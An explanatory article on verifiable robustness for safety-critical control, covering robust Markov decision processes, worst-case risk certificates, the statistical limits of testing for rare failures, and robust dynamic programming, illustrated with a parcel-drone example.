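# Verifiable robustness: what can be guaranteed about safety-critical decisions when the model is uncertain

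## Policies, uncertain models and the form of a safety guarantee

A decision procedure, such as the software that steers a drone or tells a pilot to climb, is verifiably robust when a checkable argument shows that it meets a stated safety requirement under every model in a stated set, and not only under the conditions in which it was tested. This property matters most where a wrong decision can kill people and nobody knows exactly how the surroundings behave. In *Decision-making under uncertainty*, a position paper on planning with imperfect models, Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) argue that strict safety requirements in such settings call for decisions that are "verifiably robust against uncertainty".

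### A drone, two routes and an unknown wind

Suppose that a drone must carry a parcel across a valley. The short route runs through a narrow gap between cliffs, four cells long on the planner's map, and in each cell there is a probability p that a gust throws the drone against the rock. The detour runs over open ground, where gusts do no harm. It is long, though, and on 2 flights in 100 the battery gives out and the drone crashes, whatever the wind. (The figures are illustrative.)

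The *state* of this system is everything about the present that affects what happens next. Here it is the cell the drone is in, or the fact that it has crashed or arrived. An *action* is one of the available choices, such as heading for the gap. The *dynamics* describe how the state changes after an action. From a cell in the gap, flying on takes the drone safely out of that cell with probability 1 − p and crashes it with probability p. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and, for every state s and action a, a probability P(s, a, s′) of moving to each next state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the drone got there. Most MDPs in the literature also attach a reward to each step, but for safety the quantity of interest is the probability of reaching a bad state.

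A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action from the available information. Control engineers call it a controller when it steers a physical system. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), a set of lecture notes, allows a policy to depend on the whole history and to pick actions at random. The simplest kind assigns one fixed action to each state. Only two policies matter for the drone, taking the gap and taking the detour.

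If p is known, the choice is a matter of arithmetic, because the drone crashes in the gap with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴. The operator has logged one dangerous gust in 250 cells flown in similar terrain, and so estimates p at 0.004. At that value the crash risk is 1.6% through the gap and 2% on the detour, so a planner that uses the estimate sends the drone through the gap. But one gust in 250 cells is too little evidence to rule out a true value of 0.001 or 0.02.

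| Gust probability per cell | Crash risk, short route | Crash risk, detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.4% | 2% |
| 0.004 (the estimate) | 1.6% | 2% |
| 0.02 | 7.8% | 2% |

The ranking of the two routes reverses once p exceeds roughly 0.005, so an error of about 0.001 in p is enough to pick the wrong one. If the true value of p is 0.02, the policy that was optimal in the model is almost four times as dangerous as the alternative. The same problem arises beyond the drone example. Badings and colleagues write in a 2023 position paper that optimal policies are usually very sensitive to small changes in the transition probabilities, and Grand-Clément warns that a policy that performs well for the estimated probabilities may not perform well for others, even close ones.

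Optimisation makes the problem worse. A planner that compares many routes picks the one with the lowest estimated risk, and that route is more likely than the others to have had its risk underestimated. The predicted risk of the chosen policy therefore tends to be too low, even if each individual estimate is unbiased.

### Chance and ignorance

The operator in the valley faces two kinds of uncertainty. Even if the operator knew p exactly, they could not predict whether the next flight would meet a gust. This chance within known dynamics is called aleatoric uncertainty. The operator also does not know p, and this lack of knowledge about which dynamics are the true ones is called *model uncertainty*, or epistemic uncertainty. More data reduce model uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

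Badings and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car. If a driver presses the accelerator with the same force ten times, the car will reach ten slightly different speeds because of small effects that nobody can track. The car's mass, however, is one fixed number. Someone may know only that it lies between 950 and 1,050 kg, but better scales would narrow that range. Badings and colleagues see no logical ground for treating the mass as random without information on which values are likelier. The drone's case mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, because the operator does not know a probability. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (2021) describes a drone in a valley in the same way, with a different model for each weather condition and, within each model, some probability that the wind pushes the drone off course.

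One could instead assign a probability to each value of p and average the risk. If the operator gives the three values in the table equal weight, the average risk for the short route is about 3.3%. This approach is reasonable when there are good grounds for the weights, but the average is not the risk in any actual valley. In a valley where p is 0.02, the risk is 7.8% on every flight, and the lower risk in calmer valleys does not protect the people underneath.

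The alternative is to put every model the operator is unwilling to rule out into an *uncertainty set*, U, and judge a policy by its performance on the worst of them. Here U contains all models with p between 0.001 and 0.02. An MDP whose transition probabilities are known only to lie in such a set is called a *robust MDP*, or an *interval MDP* if ranges define the set. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a game in which an opponent, conventionally called "nature", picks the model in the set that is worst for the policy. The detour does better against this opponent, with a risk of 2% compared with 7.8%. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) gives a drone example in which the robust policy also takes the longer route, which is overly cautious on calm days.

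In *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise*, Badings, Abate and colleagues (2021) tested the benefit of planning with a set of possible probabilities instead of single estimates. A simulated drone in heavy turbulence had to reach a goal within 64 time steps while avoiding unsafe regions, with a probability of at least 0.75. They divided the space of positions and velocities into 25,515 regions and estimated the transition probabilities between them from samples of the turbulence. They built one model that treated the observed frequencies as exact and another that put an interval around each, then ran each controller 10,000 times in simulation. With exact frequencies, the controllers succeeded much less often than the model had predicted. With intervals, the predicted lower bound on the probability of success held at every sample size, and it reached the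 required 0.75 from 3,200 samples on. The simulated flights used the same turbulence model as the samples, so the experiment shows protection against having too few data but does not test what happens if the turbulence model itself is wrong.

### The guarantee and its parts

Most guarantees in this field are variants of one statement about a policy π:

**For every model P in U, the probability that π leads to an unsafe state within T steps is at most ε.**

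The highest such probability over all models in U is the policy's *worst-case risk*, so the statement means that the worst-case risk is at most ε. Later sections cover how to compute it, but each part of the statement already commits the engineer to a good deal.

The unsafe states, the starting states and the period T make up the *safety specification*, a precise statement of what must not happen, from where and for how long. Two values of ε are comparable only if they cover the same period. For example, a 2% risk of a crash per flight becomes an 87% chance of at least one crash over 100 independent flights.

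"For every model in U" can mean that a single unknown model holds throughout, or that the model may change at every step, as when the wind picks up halfway through the gap. A guarantee against changing models also covers a fixed one, but a guarantee for a fixed model may not hold if the model changes. If the model is fixed, a policy can learn about it from what it observes. Grand-Clément gives an example with two possible models, in which one action leads to a good state under one model and to a bad state under the other. In this example, a policy that tries an action once, observes where it led and then keeps choosing whichever action works has a better worst case than any policy without memory.

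The bound ε limits the chance of failure that remains once a model is fixed. More data about the wind does not make gusts rarer, but it can shrink the set U of possible models, which may let an engineer prove a smaller ε.

When U is built from data, the true model can lie outside it because the sample was unrepresentative, for example if the log covers an unusually calm month. The guarantee therefore holds with *confidence level* 1 − δ, meaning that it is true with at least that probability over the random draw of the data. This follows because a well-built set contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ, and the bound covers every model in the set. The confidence level still applies if the operator used the same data to choose the policy, since the bound holds across the whole set for whichever policy is chosen. Some methods bound the risk of the learned policy directly, without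 using a set. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) presents one such method, and its guarantees also hold with confidence 1 − δ over the draw of the data.

The risks ε and δ affect a fleet differently. With ε at 2%, crashes are scattered across many flights, and the operator can plan for them. A δ of 5% means that one data set in twenty may yield a false certificate, and every drone that relies on such a certificate flies at a risk nobody has bounded.

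### When the permitted risk is zero

If ε is zero, no sequence of outcomes that any model in U allows may lead to an unsafe state. It then matters only whether an outcome is possible, not how likely it is. Neither of the drone's routes qualifies, because every p in the range is above zero and the battery can fail on the detour, so the drone does not deliver the parcel.

Many methods for robust MDPs assume that all models in the set agree on which transitions are possible, a condition that Suilen and colleagues call graph preservation. Under that assumption, a policy with zero risk over T steps in one model has zero risk in all of them, however wide the probability ranges are. The guarantee then depends on the claim that certain transitions cannot occur. Data alone cannot establish that claim, since an event that has never happened in 250 trials may still happen in the next.

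Engineers who want ε = 0 usually assume a physical bound, for example that the wind never exceeds 15 metres per second, and show that the controller copes with every wind up to that speed. The tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of guarantee from a probabilistic one for physical systems generally: safety holds either for all disturbances within a bounded set or in probability under a stated distribution. In drone planning, according to *Tight Collision Probability for UAV Motion Planning in Uncertain Environment* (2023), most earlier work either limits the chance of a collision or assumes a bound on disturbances such as wind. A zero-risk guarantee is stronger within its bound, but it does not cover a gust of 16 metres per second. A guarantee with a small positive ε can take rare strong gusts into account, provided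 the models in U give them a realistic probability.

### What "verifiable" describes

A *certificate* is a checkable argument or computed bound showing that a policy meets its safety specification for every model in the uncertainty set. *Verifiable robustness* is robustness backed by a certificate. *Empirical robustness* is robustness inferred from good results in tests, simulations or attempted attacks. In their survey of the testing of safety-critical systems, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) define a failure as any violation of the specification and describe simulation as the usual way to look for failures. A single failure proves that the policy violates its specification, but a search that finds none may have missed failures in the cases it did not reach. The next section discusses how far statistics can address this gap. A verification method avoids the gap if it is *sound*, which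 means that it never declares a system safe when the system is unsafe under some model in U.

"Verifiable" describes the kind of evidence, not how much it establishes. "The short route crashes on at most 7.8% of flights, for every p between 0.001 and 0.02" is a valid certificate, but few people would accept the policy it describes. "At most 100%" is also valid, and needs no computation. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that their problem has trivial solutions of this sort, such as a very high risk bound or a very low promised performance, so they look for tight bounds. To judge a formal guarantee, a reader therefore needs to know U, T, ε and δ.

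The opposite mistake is to treat a missing certificate as a sign of danger. If p is really 0.001, the short route crashes on 0.4% of flights, a fifth of the detour's certified 2%. An operator who chose the detour accepted a higher risk of a crash to guard against winds that do not occur in this valley. In the literature, *conservatism* means losing performance or rejecting safe behaviour because the certificate must also hold for models other than the true one. Better use of the same data can reduce it. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) uses the fact that one unknown quantity often governs many transitions, as one wind governs all four cells of the gap. This gives tighter sets and substantially stronger certified guarantees.

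*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) considers problems in which the policy cannot observe the full state, as when fog hides the drone's position. Sampling-based planners can handle large problems of this kind but give no formal guarantee of correctness, while methods that do give one often fail to scale. Many policies therefore go uncertified because proving them correct is infeasible.

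### Origins

Judging a choice by its worst case goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, whose mid-twentieth-century maximin rule recommends the option whose worst outcome is best. Control engineers took up the idea from the late 1970s as robust control, partly in reaction to design methods of the previous two decades that made no explicit allowance for errors in the model. Grand-Clément traces the robust version for MDPs to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave, though the field became active only in the 2000s. Givan, Leach and Dean published their interval model in 2000, and in 2005 Nilim and El Ghaoui and, independently, Iyengar worked out the theory that *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) and much other current work cite as the starting point. Engineers then began to train controllers from data, which changed what needed certifying. The main annual conference on control has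 held sessions on such controllers since 2016, with 182 papers in the first ten years. Schoellig and colleagues, who organised or contributed to these sessions, list the guarantees that come with each family of methods, and they list "none intrinsic" for model-free reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error without a model of the dynamics.

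## What testing can and cannot establish

When a controller has no intrinsic guarantee, its developers test it by running it thousands of times under varied conditions, and treat it as robust if it seldom fails. This testing can establish a good deal about failures that happen once in a thousand flights, but very little about failures that happen once in a billion hours or that a determined opponent could provoke.

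### How engineers test for robustness

The most common method is to simulate the system under randomly sampled conditions. For the parcel drone, an engineer would randomly draw a gust probability, a battery condition and a payload, simulate the flight, record whether the drone crashed, and repeat with new draws. The share of flights that crash estimates the average risk over the distribution the engineer sampled from. This works even for systems too complicated to analyse, but it does not give the worst-case risk, because the samples may miss a narrow range of conditions in which the drone always crashes.

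Developers can also vary the conditions during training. With randomised dynamics, the wind, mass or friction changes with each practice run, so the policy cannot learn to depend on one value. In adversarial training, a second program picks the disturbances that most worsen the policy's performance. Both techniques tend to produce policies that cope better with unfamiliar conditions, but neither bounds the risk, because the developers only see how the policy performs in the conditions they tried.

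Stress tests concentrate on conditions that engineers expect to be hard, such as a full payload in a crosswind with a weak battery. A failure search uses an optimiser to choose the conditions automatically. The optimiser changes them step by step, keeps the changes that bring the drone closer to the cliff, and stops when the drone crashes or the computing budget runs out. This is often the quickest way to find a fault.

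Trials of the real machine test the whole system, including the parts that nobody thought to describe, which no analysis of a model can do. If the drone's radio disturbs its altimeter, or the parcel swings on its strap, a flight test may reveal the problem even though the model contains neither a radio nor a strap. A proof about that model would still be valid, but it would not prevent a crash caused by either problem.

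Targeted tests do not always remove more risk than ordinary use does, as *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) shows with a simple model of self-driving cars. Suppose a car has a single fault, which causes a failure in a fraction q of randomly encountered situations, and engineers repair it as soon as a test exposes it. The fault survives t random tests with probability (1 − q)ᵗ. If each targeted test exposes the fault with probability d, the fault survives t targeted tests with probability (1 − d)ᵗ, so targeting helps only if d is larger than q. If q is 1 in 10,000, for example, 10,000 random tests miss the fault 37% of the time. The same number of targeted tests would almost never miss it if d were 1 in 1,000, but would miss it 90% of the time if they were aimed at the wrong situations and d were 1 in 100,000.

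The number of faults found is a poor guide to safety because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao and colleagues cite an old study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing many of those may improve safety less than repairing one that causes a failure every few years.

### What a clean record proves

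Suppose that a system has completed n independent trials without a failure, and that each trial had the same unknown probability q of failing. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q were large, the record would be a remarkable stroke of luck. At 95% confidence, one rules out every q for which that chance is below 5%. The largest value that remains satisfies

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is very nearly −q, and therefore

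**q ≈ 3/n.**

If a system completes n trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure probability is at most about 3/n. In the terms of the previous section, ε is 3/n and δ is 5%. After 300 flights without a crash, the drone's operator can claim a risk of at most 1% per flight. About 150 such flights are enough to support the 2% figure for the detour.

Raising the confidence level to 99% replaces the 3 with 4.6, which requires only about 50% more trials, but making the bound on the failure probability ten times lower requires ten times as many. A single failure during testing raises the 3 to about 4.7. If the engineers then repair the fault, they have a new system, and strictly speaking its test record starts again from zero.

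For a machine that runs continuously, hours take the place of trials. At a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the chance of getting through t hours without a failure is e^(−t/1,000,000,000), which falls to 5% at about 3 billion hours. A year has some 8,766 hours, so a single unit would have to run for about 342,000 years. A thousand units running side by side would need 342 years. (A later section covers which industries ask for rates of this order.)

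### Life-critical software

In 1993, Butler and Finelli, two engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, turned this kind of arithmetic into a general argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or one in about ten billion hours. At that rate, testers would wait an average of 1,141,550 years for the first failure with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units. These figures are not directly comparable with the 342,000 years above because they are expected waiting times at a stricter failure rate.

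They then examined two ways around the problem. One is to track how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs and extrapolate the trend. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first repair and 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

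The other is redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one execution in a million and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about three executions in a trillion. At one execution per second, the system then fails with a probability of about one in 100 million per hour. Butler and Finelli point out that without independence, this probability could be anywhere up to about 1%. Knight and Leveson had already tested 27 versions on a million inputs and found many more shared errors than independence would predict. Showing that a particular set of versions fails independently, at the required level, takes as much testing as the original problem.

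The argument is weaker for systems that decide rarely. If a system makes one decision a day and testers can check each decision in a tenth of a second, the expected wait in the same calculation drops to 1.3 years. Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. The 1993 arithmetic still applies to a flight controller that handles ten or more inputs a second.

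### Test miles for self-driving cars

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked the same question about self-driving cars for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. Their benchmark was the 2013 record of human drivers in the United States, with 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| What the test drives should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
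|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. When Kalra and Paddock were writing, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale.

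Fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars. Waymo, which came out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By its own count, its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

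These results agree with the RAND figures. The table suggests that a few hundred million miles are plenty to compare injuries, and fewer are enough when the difference is much larger than 20%. Waymo publishes no separate comparison of deaths because the mileage is still too low for a statistically significant one.

The cars also drove most of these miles after they had begun to carry passengers, whereas RAND had asked what developers could show beforehand. The record pools miles from many software releases, while the 3/n bound applies to one fixed system. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explicitly limits reliability claims based on tests to the version of the software tested. Waymo assesses each new release through a separate process, and notes that splitting the miles by release would leave too little data for each.

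### When the tests do not resemble use

The derivation of 3/n assumes that the trials are independent and have the same failure probability. Three hundred flights on one calm afternoon are not independent, because they share the same weather, and are closer to one trial than to three hundred. The bound applies to service only if the trials also include the conditions found in service, in the same proportions.

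Suppose the drone completes 3,000 test flights without a crash, but only 30 of them (1%) take place in strong wind. The bound on its risk is 0.1% per flight for that mix of weather. Thirty flights without a crash are compatible with a crash probability of nearly 10% in strong wind. If 10% of flights in service take place in strong wind, the overall risk could be close to 1% per flight, ten times the bound. If a condition is missing from the tests entirely, they support no bound for it. For example, none of Waymo's cities in the mid-2026 data gets much snow, so its crash rates don't show how safe the cars would be in snow.

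Testing in simulation adds another source of error, because the simulator differs from the world. Zhao and colleagues split the disagreement between a simulated and a real failure rate into three parts: sampling error in the simulation, sampling error on the road, and the simulator's bias. Running more simulations reduces only the first. In their illustrative example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The simulator fails their test of agreement, and still fails when the number of simulated runs is doubled. An improved simulator, with 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%), passes.

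The check works because near misses are common. When the failures of interest are very rare, the road sample will usually contain none, so a simulator that wrongly produces none will appear to match it. Zhao and colleagues therefore want separate evidence that the simulator's physics is right.

### When an opponent chooses the conditions

A failure on one random input in a billion hardly matters if inputs are random, but an opponent who can find that input and supply it at will can make the system fail every time. The 3/n bound doesn't protect against this, because it limits the average failure rate only for inputs drawn the way the testers drew theirs. Testers can imitate opponents, but they then learn only how the system performs against the opponents they thought of.

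Image classifiers have the longest record of this problem. Changes to a picture too slight for a person to notice can make a classifier mistake a dog for a cat. Researchers have proposed many defences and tested them against the attacks known at the time. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined nine recent defences and overcame six completely and one partially. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues overcame thirteen more, most of which had been tested against attackers who supposedly knew the defence. The defences had done well in their original tests partly because the attacks were weak.

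Defences have improved since, but the way researchers evaluate them is still weak. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks across 181 image classifiers. They found that earlier benchmarks for one realistic class of attack had understated the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73, because they assumed a less well-prepared attacker. The defended models were also less accurate on ordinary pictures, averaging 87.7% on one standard set of small images, compared with 94.0% for undefended models.

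*Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) states that adversarial training gives the strongest empirical robustness of any defence, but that no empirical defence is guaranteed to hold against attacks invented later. Some defences come with proofs, though they require a lot of computation and have limits that a later section discusses.

Great skill does not remove the problem, as research on Go programs has shown. Wang and colleagues trained opponents to beat KataGo, and these opponents won more than 97% of their games against it at settings where it plays at a superhuman level. Human amateurs could beat these same opponents. Tseng and colleagues then tried several ways of hardening Go programs, including repeated training against such opponents. The hardened programs resisted the opponents they had met in training, but newly trained ones still beat them. KataGo had played an enormous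 number of games against itself and won nearly all its games against people, which was good evidence of its average strength but little evidence of how it would perform in the worst case.

### Getting by with fewer trials

The figures so far are for testers who treat the system as a black box and test it under whatever conditions arise. Testers who know more can do much better, and Kalra and Paddock recommended accelerated and simulated testing to supplement road miles. Evaluating each method requires asking where the extra knowledge comes from.

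Rare-event simulation makes dangerous conditions more frequent than they are in reality, then corrects the risk estimate for the difference. In importance sampling, its best-known form, an engineer draws conditions from a riskier distribution and weights each failure by the ratio of its natural probability to its probability in the test. Suppose a violent gust strikes one drone flight in 100,000 and causes a crash in one in ten of those flights, so the risk of such a crash is one in a million per flight. Estimating this risk with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100 million ordinary simulated flights. If every simulated flight includes a violent gust, about 900 are enough, and the engineer divides the resulting crash rate by 100,000.

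That division assumes that the frequency of violent gusts is known. If they are three times as common as assumed, the estimate is three times too low, and further simulation will never reveal the error. The method also assumes that the simulator models violent gusts correctly and that the drone does not crash for other reasons.

In a related technique called splitting, testers save the state of the simulated flights that come closest to disaster and restart many copies from those points. If a crash requires six successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten, a few thousand short runs can estimate a risk of one in a million. Splitting needs a sensible measure of how close a flight is to disaster, and there is no such measure for a software fault that occurs without warning.

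In structured test design, engineers divide the conditions of use into types, test each type separately, and add up the failure rates, each weighted by how often its type occurs. They can then run most of the tests on the types that contribute most to the uncertainty. A physical argument may reduce the number of tests further. If a drone that survives a gust of 15 metres per second must also survive any weaker one, tests at that speed can replace tests at lower speeds. These reductions depend on a complete list of types, correct weights, and a correct physical argument. Zhao and colleagues stress that testing every type on the list does not by itself yield a failure probability.

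Finally, the testers may have good reasons to trust the system before the first trial. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which revisits the RAND analysis, takes such reasons into account with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The testers state only a few defensible beliefs about the failure rate, because few people could justify a full probability distribution for it. The method then uses the least favourable distribution consistent with those beliefs.

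A simple case shows what this can save. Let the assessors be 90% sure that the failure probability is far below the target ε, and let them say nothing about the other 10%. The least favourable assumption puts that 10% just above ε, where failures are rarest and a clean record is least informative. After n clean trials, the probability that the system misses its target is then about

0.1(1 − ε)ⁿ / (0.9 + 0.1(1 − ε)ⁿ),

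which falls to 5% at n ≈ 0.75/ε. That is a quarter of the 3/ε trials that a tester without prior beliefs would need. Assessors who start out only 50% sure save almost nothing, and those who start out 95% sure need no trials at all, so the prior belief can end up carrying the whole claim.

The 2020 study finds a substantial benefit only where the design itself gives strong grounds to expect safety before road testing. Zhao and colleagues think that turning such grounds into defensible numbers for a self-driving car is still an open problem. A proof that covers part of the design could provide some of these grounds.

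## Computing the worst case in finite models

When a system has finitely many states and actions, engineers can calculate the worst-case risk instead of estimating it from trials. The standard method, *robust dynamic programming*, works backwards from the end of the mission. At each step, it calculates the risk of the policy's action using the most harmful probabilities in the uncertainty set. The easiest models to work through by hand are interval MDPs, which Givan, Leach and Dean (1997) introduced in *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes*.

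### Two routes and three outcomes

Suppose that each of the parcel drone's routes now has three possible outcomes. The drone reaches the goal, crashes, or gets into trouble, which means that it is still in the air but almost out of battery. From trouble it struggles on and either crashes or reaches the goal. The operator accepts a crash risk of at most 3.5% per delivery. (The figures are again illustrative, and a later section explains how data can justify such ranges.)

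| | Goal | Trouble | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, range | 0.90 to 0.98 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.005 to 0.03 |
| Short route, estimate | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Detour, range | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0 to 0.005 |
| Detour, estimate | 0.85 | 0.148 | 0.002 |

Trouble ends in a crash with a probability between 0.05 and 0.15, estimated at 0.10.

With the estimates, the crash risk is 0.01 + 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.013 for the short route and 0.002 + 0.148 × 0.10 = 0.0168 for the detour. Both routes are well within the limit, and a planner that treats the estimates as exact takes the short one.

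### The recursion

Let Vₜ(s) be the lowest crash risk that a policy can guarantee from state s with t steps left, whatever probabilities nature picks. With no steps left, V₀(s) is 1 if the drone has crashed and 0 otherwise. A crashed drone stays crashed, so its value is always 1. For every other state,

**Vₜ₊₁(s) = min over actions a of [ max over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) Vₜ(s′) ],**

where U(s, a) contains every distribution over next states that the uncertainty set allows for action a in state s, and the sum runs over the next states s′.

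To see why this is right, suppose that the values for t steps are correct. If the policy picks a and nature picks P, the drone moves to s′ with probability P(s′), and its worst-case risk from there is Vₜ(s′). The total risk is the average of these values, weighted by P. Nature chooses P to maximize this average and the policy chooses a to minimize it, which gives the maximum inside the minimum. The argument relies on the important assumption that nature's choice now does not restrict its later choices.

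Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proved that the recursion gives the true worst-case value under this assumption, for rewards in general. He also showed that randomising or using past history does not improve the policy, so it can depend on only the current state and the number of steps left. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, gave the corresponding recursion for costs. Replacing the minimum with a given policy's actions gives that policy's worst-case risk.

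### Finding the most harmful probabilities

The maximum over P looks like a search through infinitely many distributions. For ranges, though, sorting is enough:

1. Give every next state the lowest probability its range allows. The amount still missing from 1 is the budget.
2. Sort the next states by their current value, most dangerous first.
3. Raise each one to the top of its range, in that order, until the budget runs out.

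No other distribution is more harmful, because any change would move probability from a more dangerous state to a less dangerous one.

In the example, nature first sets the chance of a crash from trouble to 0.15, so trouble has a value of 0.15. The goal has value 0 and a crash has value 1. For the short route, the lower limits add up to 0.90 + 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.915, which leaves a budget of 0.085. Raising the crash probability to 0.03 uses 0.025 of it. The remaining 0.06 goes to trouble, which rises to 0.07, and the goal stays at 0.90. The worst-case risk is

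0.03 + 0.07 × 0.15 = 0.0405.

For the detour the lower limits add up to 0.85, so the budget is 0.15. The crash probability rises to 0.005, trouble takes the other 0.145 and reaches 0.195, and the risk is

0.005 + 0.195 × 0.15 = 0.03425.

The detour is now the better route and the only one that meets the limit of 0.035. In both cases, the probability of trouble stays below the top of its range. Using both upper limits for the short route would give 0.042, but this is impossible because probabilities of 0.03, 0.08 and at least 0.90 add up to more than 1.

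Sorting the states in the opposite order gives the best case.

| | Best case | Estimates | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0.575% | 1.3% | 4.05% |
| Detour | 0.25% | 1.68% | 3.425% |

The detour is better in both the best and worst cases but worse at the estimates. So those two cases alone show which route the operator can certify, but not which is safer in the true model.

In a longer mission the values change from round to round, and the order of danger can change with them. *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (Dean, Givan and Leach, 1997) therefore sorts by the current estimates in each round and proves that the results still converge to the right bounds.

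The extra work is manageable. Iyengar solved random problems with 500 states and 10 actions per state, using a type of set that takes more work than ranges. The robust and ordinary versions both needed about 150 rounds, and the robust one took roughly twice as long. At 2,000 states it took almost five times as long. In separate tests on when to stop a process, robust policies built for 95% confidence earned about 15% less than ordinary ones if the estimates were right, but their worst case was more than 2.5 times as good. Iyengar called these experiments preliminary and suggested that the robust policy does well because it differs from the ordinary one in only a few critical states.

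The shape of the set also affects the answer. Nilim and El Ghaoui warn that ranges can represent statistical uncertainty very poorly and lead to very conservative policies, because they let many estimates be wrong in the harmful direction at once. One alternative limits the total deviation from the estimates. If the operator could justify a total of 0.04 for the short route, only half of that probability, 0.02, could shift from the goal to a crash. With trouble still at its worst, the risk would be 0.03 + 0.03 × 0.15 = 0.0345, and the short route would narrowly pass.

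### Separate choices and linked uncertainty

The derivation assumed that nature chooses the probabilities for each state and action separately. An uncertainty set that allows this is called *rectangular*. Interval MDPs are rectangular by definition, but real uncertainty often isn't, because one cause can affect many transitions.

Suppose the valley has only two kinds of wind. A south wind gives the gap its worst-case probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, but it makes the approach to the goal easy, so trouble ends in a crash only 5% of the time. A north wind leaves the gap at its estimated values but raises the chance of a crash from trouble to 15%. The short route's risk is 0.03 + 0.07 × 0.05 = 0.0335 in a south wind and 0.01 + 0.03 × 0.15 = 0.0145 in a north wind, so it meets the limit in both. The interval calculation still gives 0.0405, because it combines the gap in a south wind with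 the approach in a north wind. The certificate is valid because the rectangular set contains both winds, but using it would mean rejecting a route that is safe enough.

Iyengar describes a purer case with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each blue or green, in an unknown mix. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The chance of red is one third whatever the mix. In a rectangular model, nature can pick one mix for the announcement and another for the reveal. If it picks no green balls for the announcement and no blue ones for the reveal, red is certain. If it picks no blue balls for the announcement and no green ones for the reveal, the chance of red falls to one ninth. The model therefore gives a range from 0.11 to 1 for a probability known to be one third.

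If the same value of an uncertain parameter is worst in every state, letting an opponent choose the value separately for each state does not make the worst case any worse. In the four-cell gap of the first section, the worst gust probability was 0.02 in every cell, so an opponent who could vary it between cells would do no more damage than one limited to a single value. An engineer can sometimes use this to predict whether a rectangular model will be too pessimistic.

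Keeping the links in the model is hard because nature's best choice in one state then depends on its choices in the others, so the recursion can no longer treat each state separately. Suilen and colleagues' survey lists results by Wiesemann and others for a fixed unknown model with discounted rewards. If the set is convex and rectangular, computing the worst case of a given policy takes polynomial time. With arbitrary links it is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known and most computer scientists expect none to exist. The best policy may also have to randomise and use the full history.

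A manageable middle ground allows links between the actions available in one state but not between different states. One of the survey's examples has an unknown probability x between 0.1 and 0.9. Action a earns 50 with probability x and 100 otherwise, and action b earns 100 with probability x and 50 otherwise. If x can depend on the chosen action, the worst-case expected earnings are 55 for either action. But a policy that chooses between them with a fair coin toss earns 75 on average for every value of x, provided that x cannot depend on the result of the toss.

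### A fixed model or a changing one

Unknown probabilities can also be linked across time. If the true probabilities are unknown but constant, an opponent who picks new ones at each step is too powerful. This makes no difference in the drone example, because the drone never visits a state twice, but it can matter for a system that returns to the same state many times.

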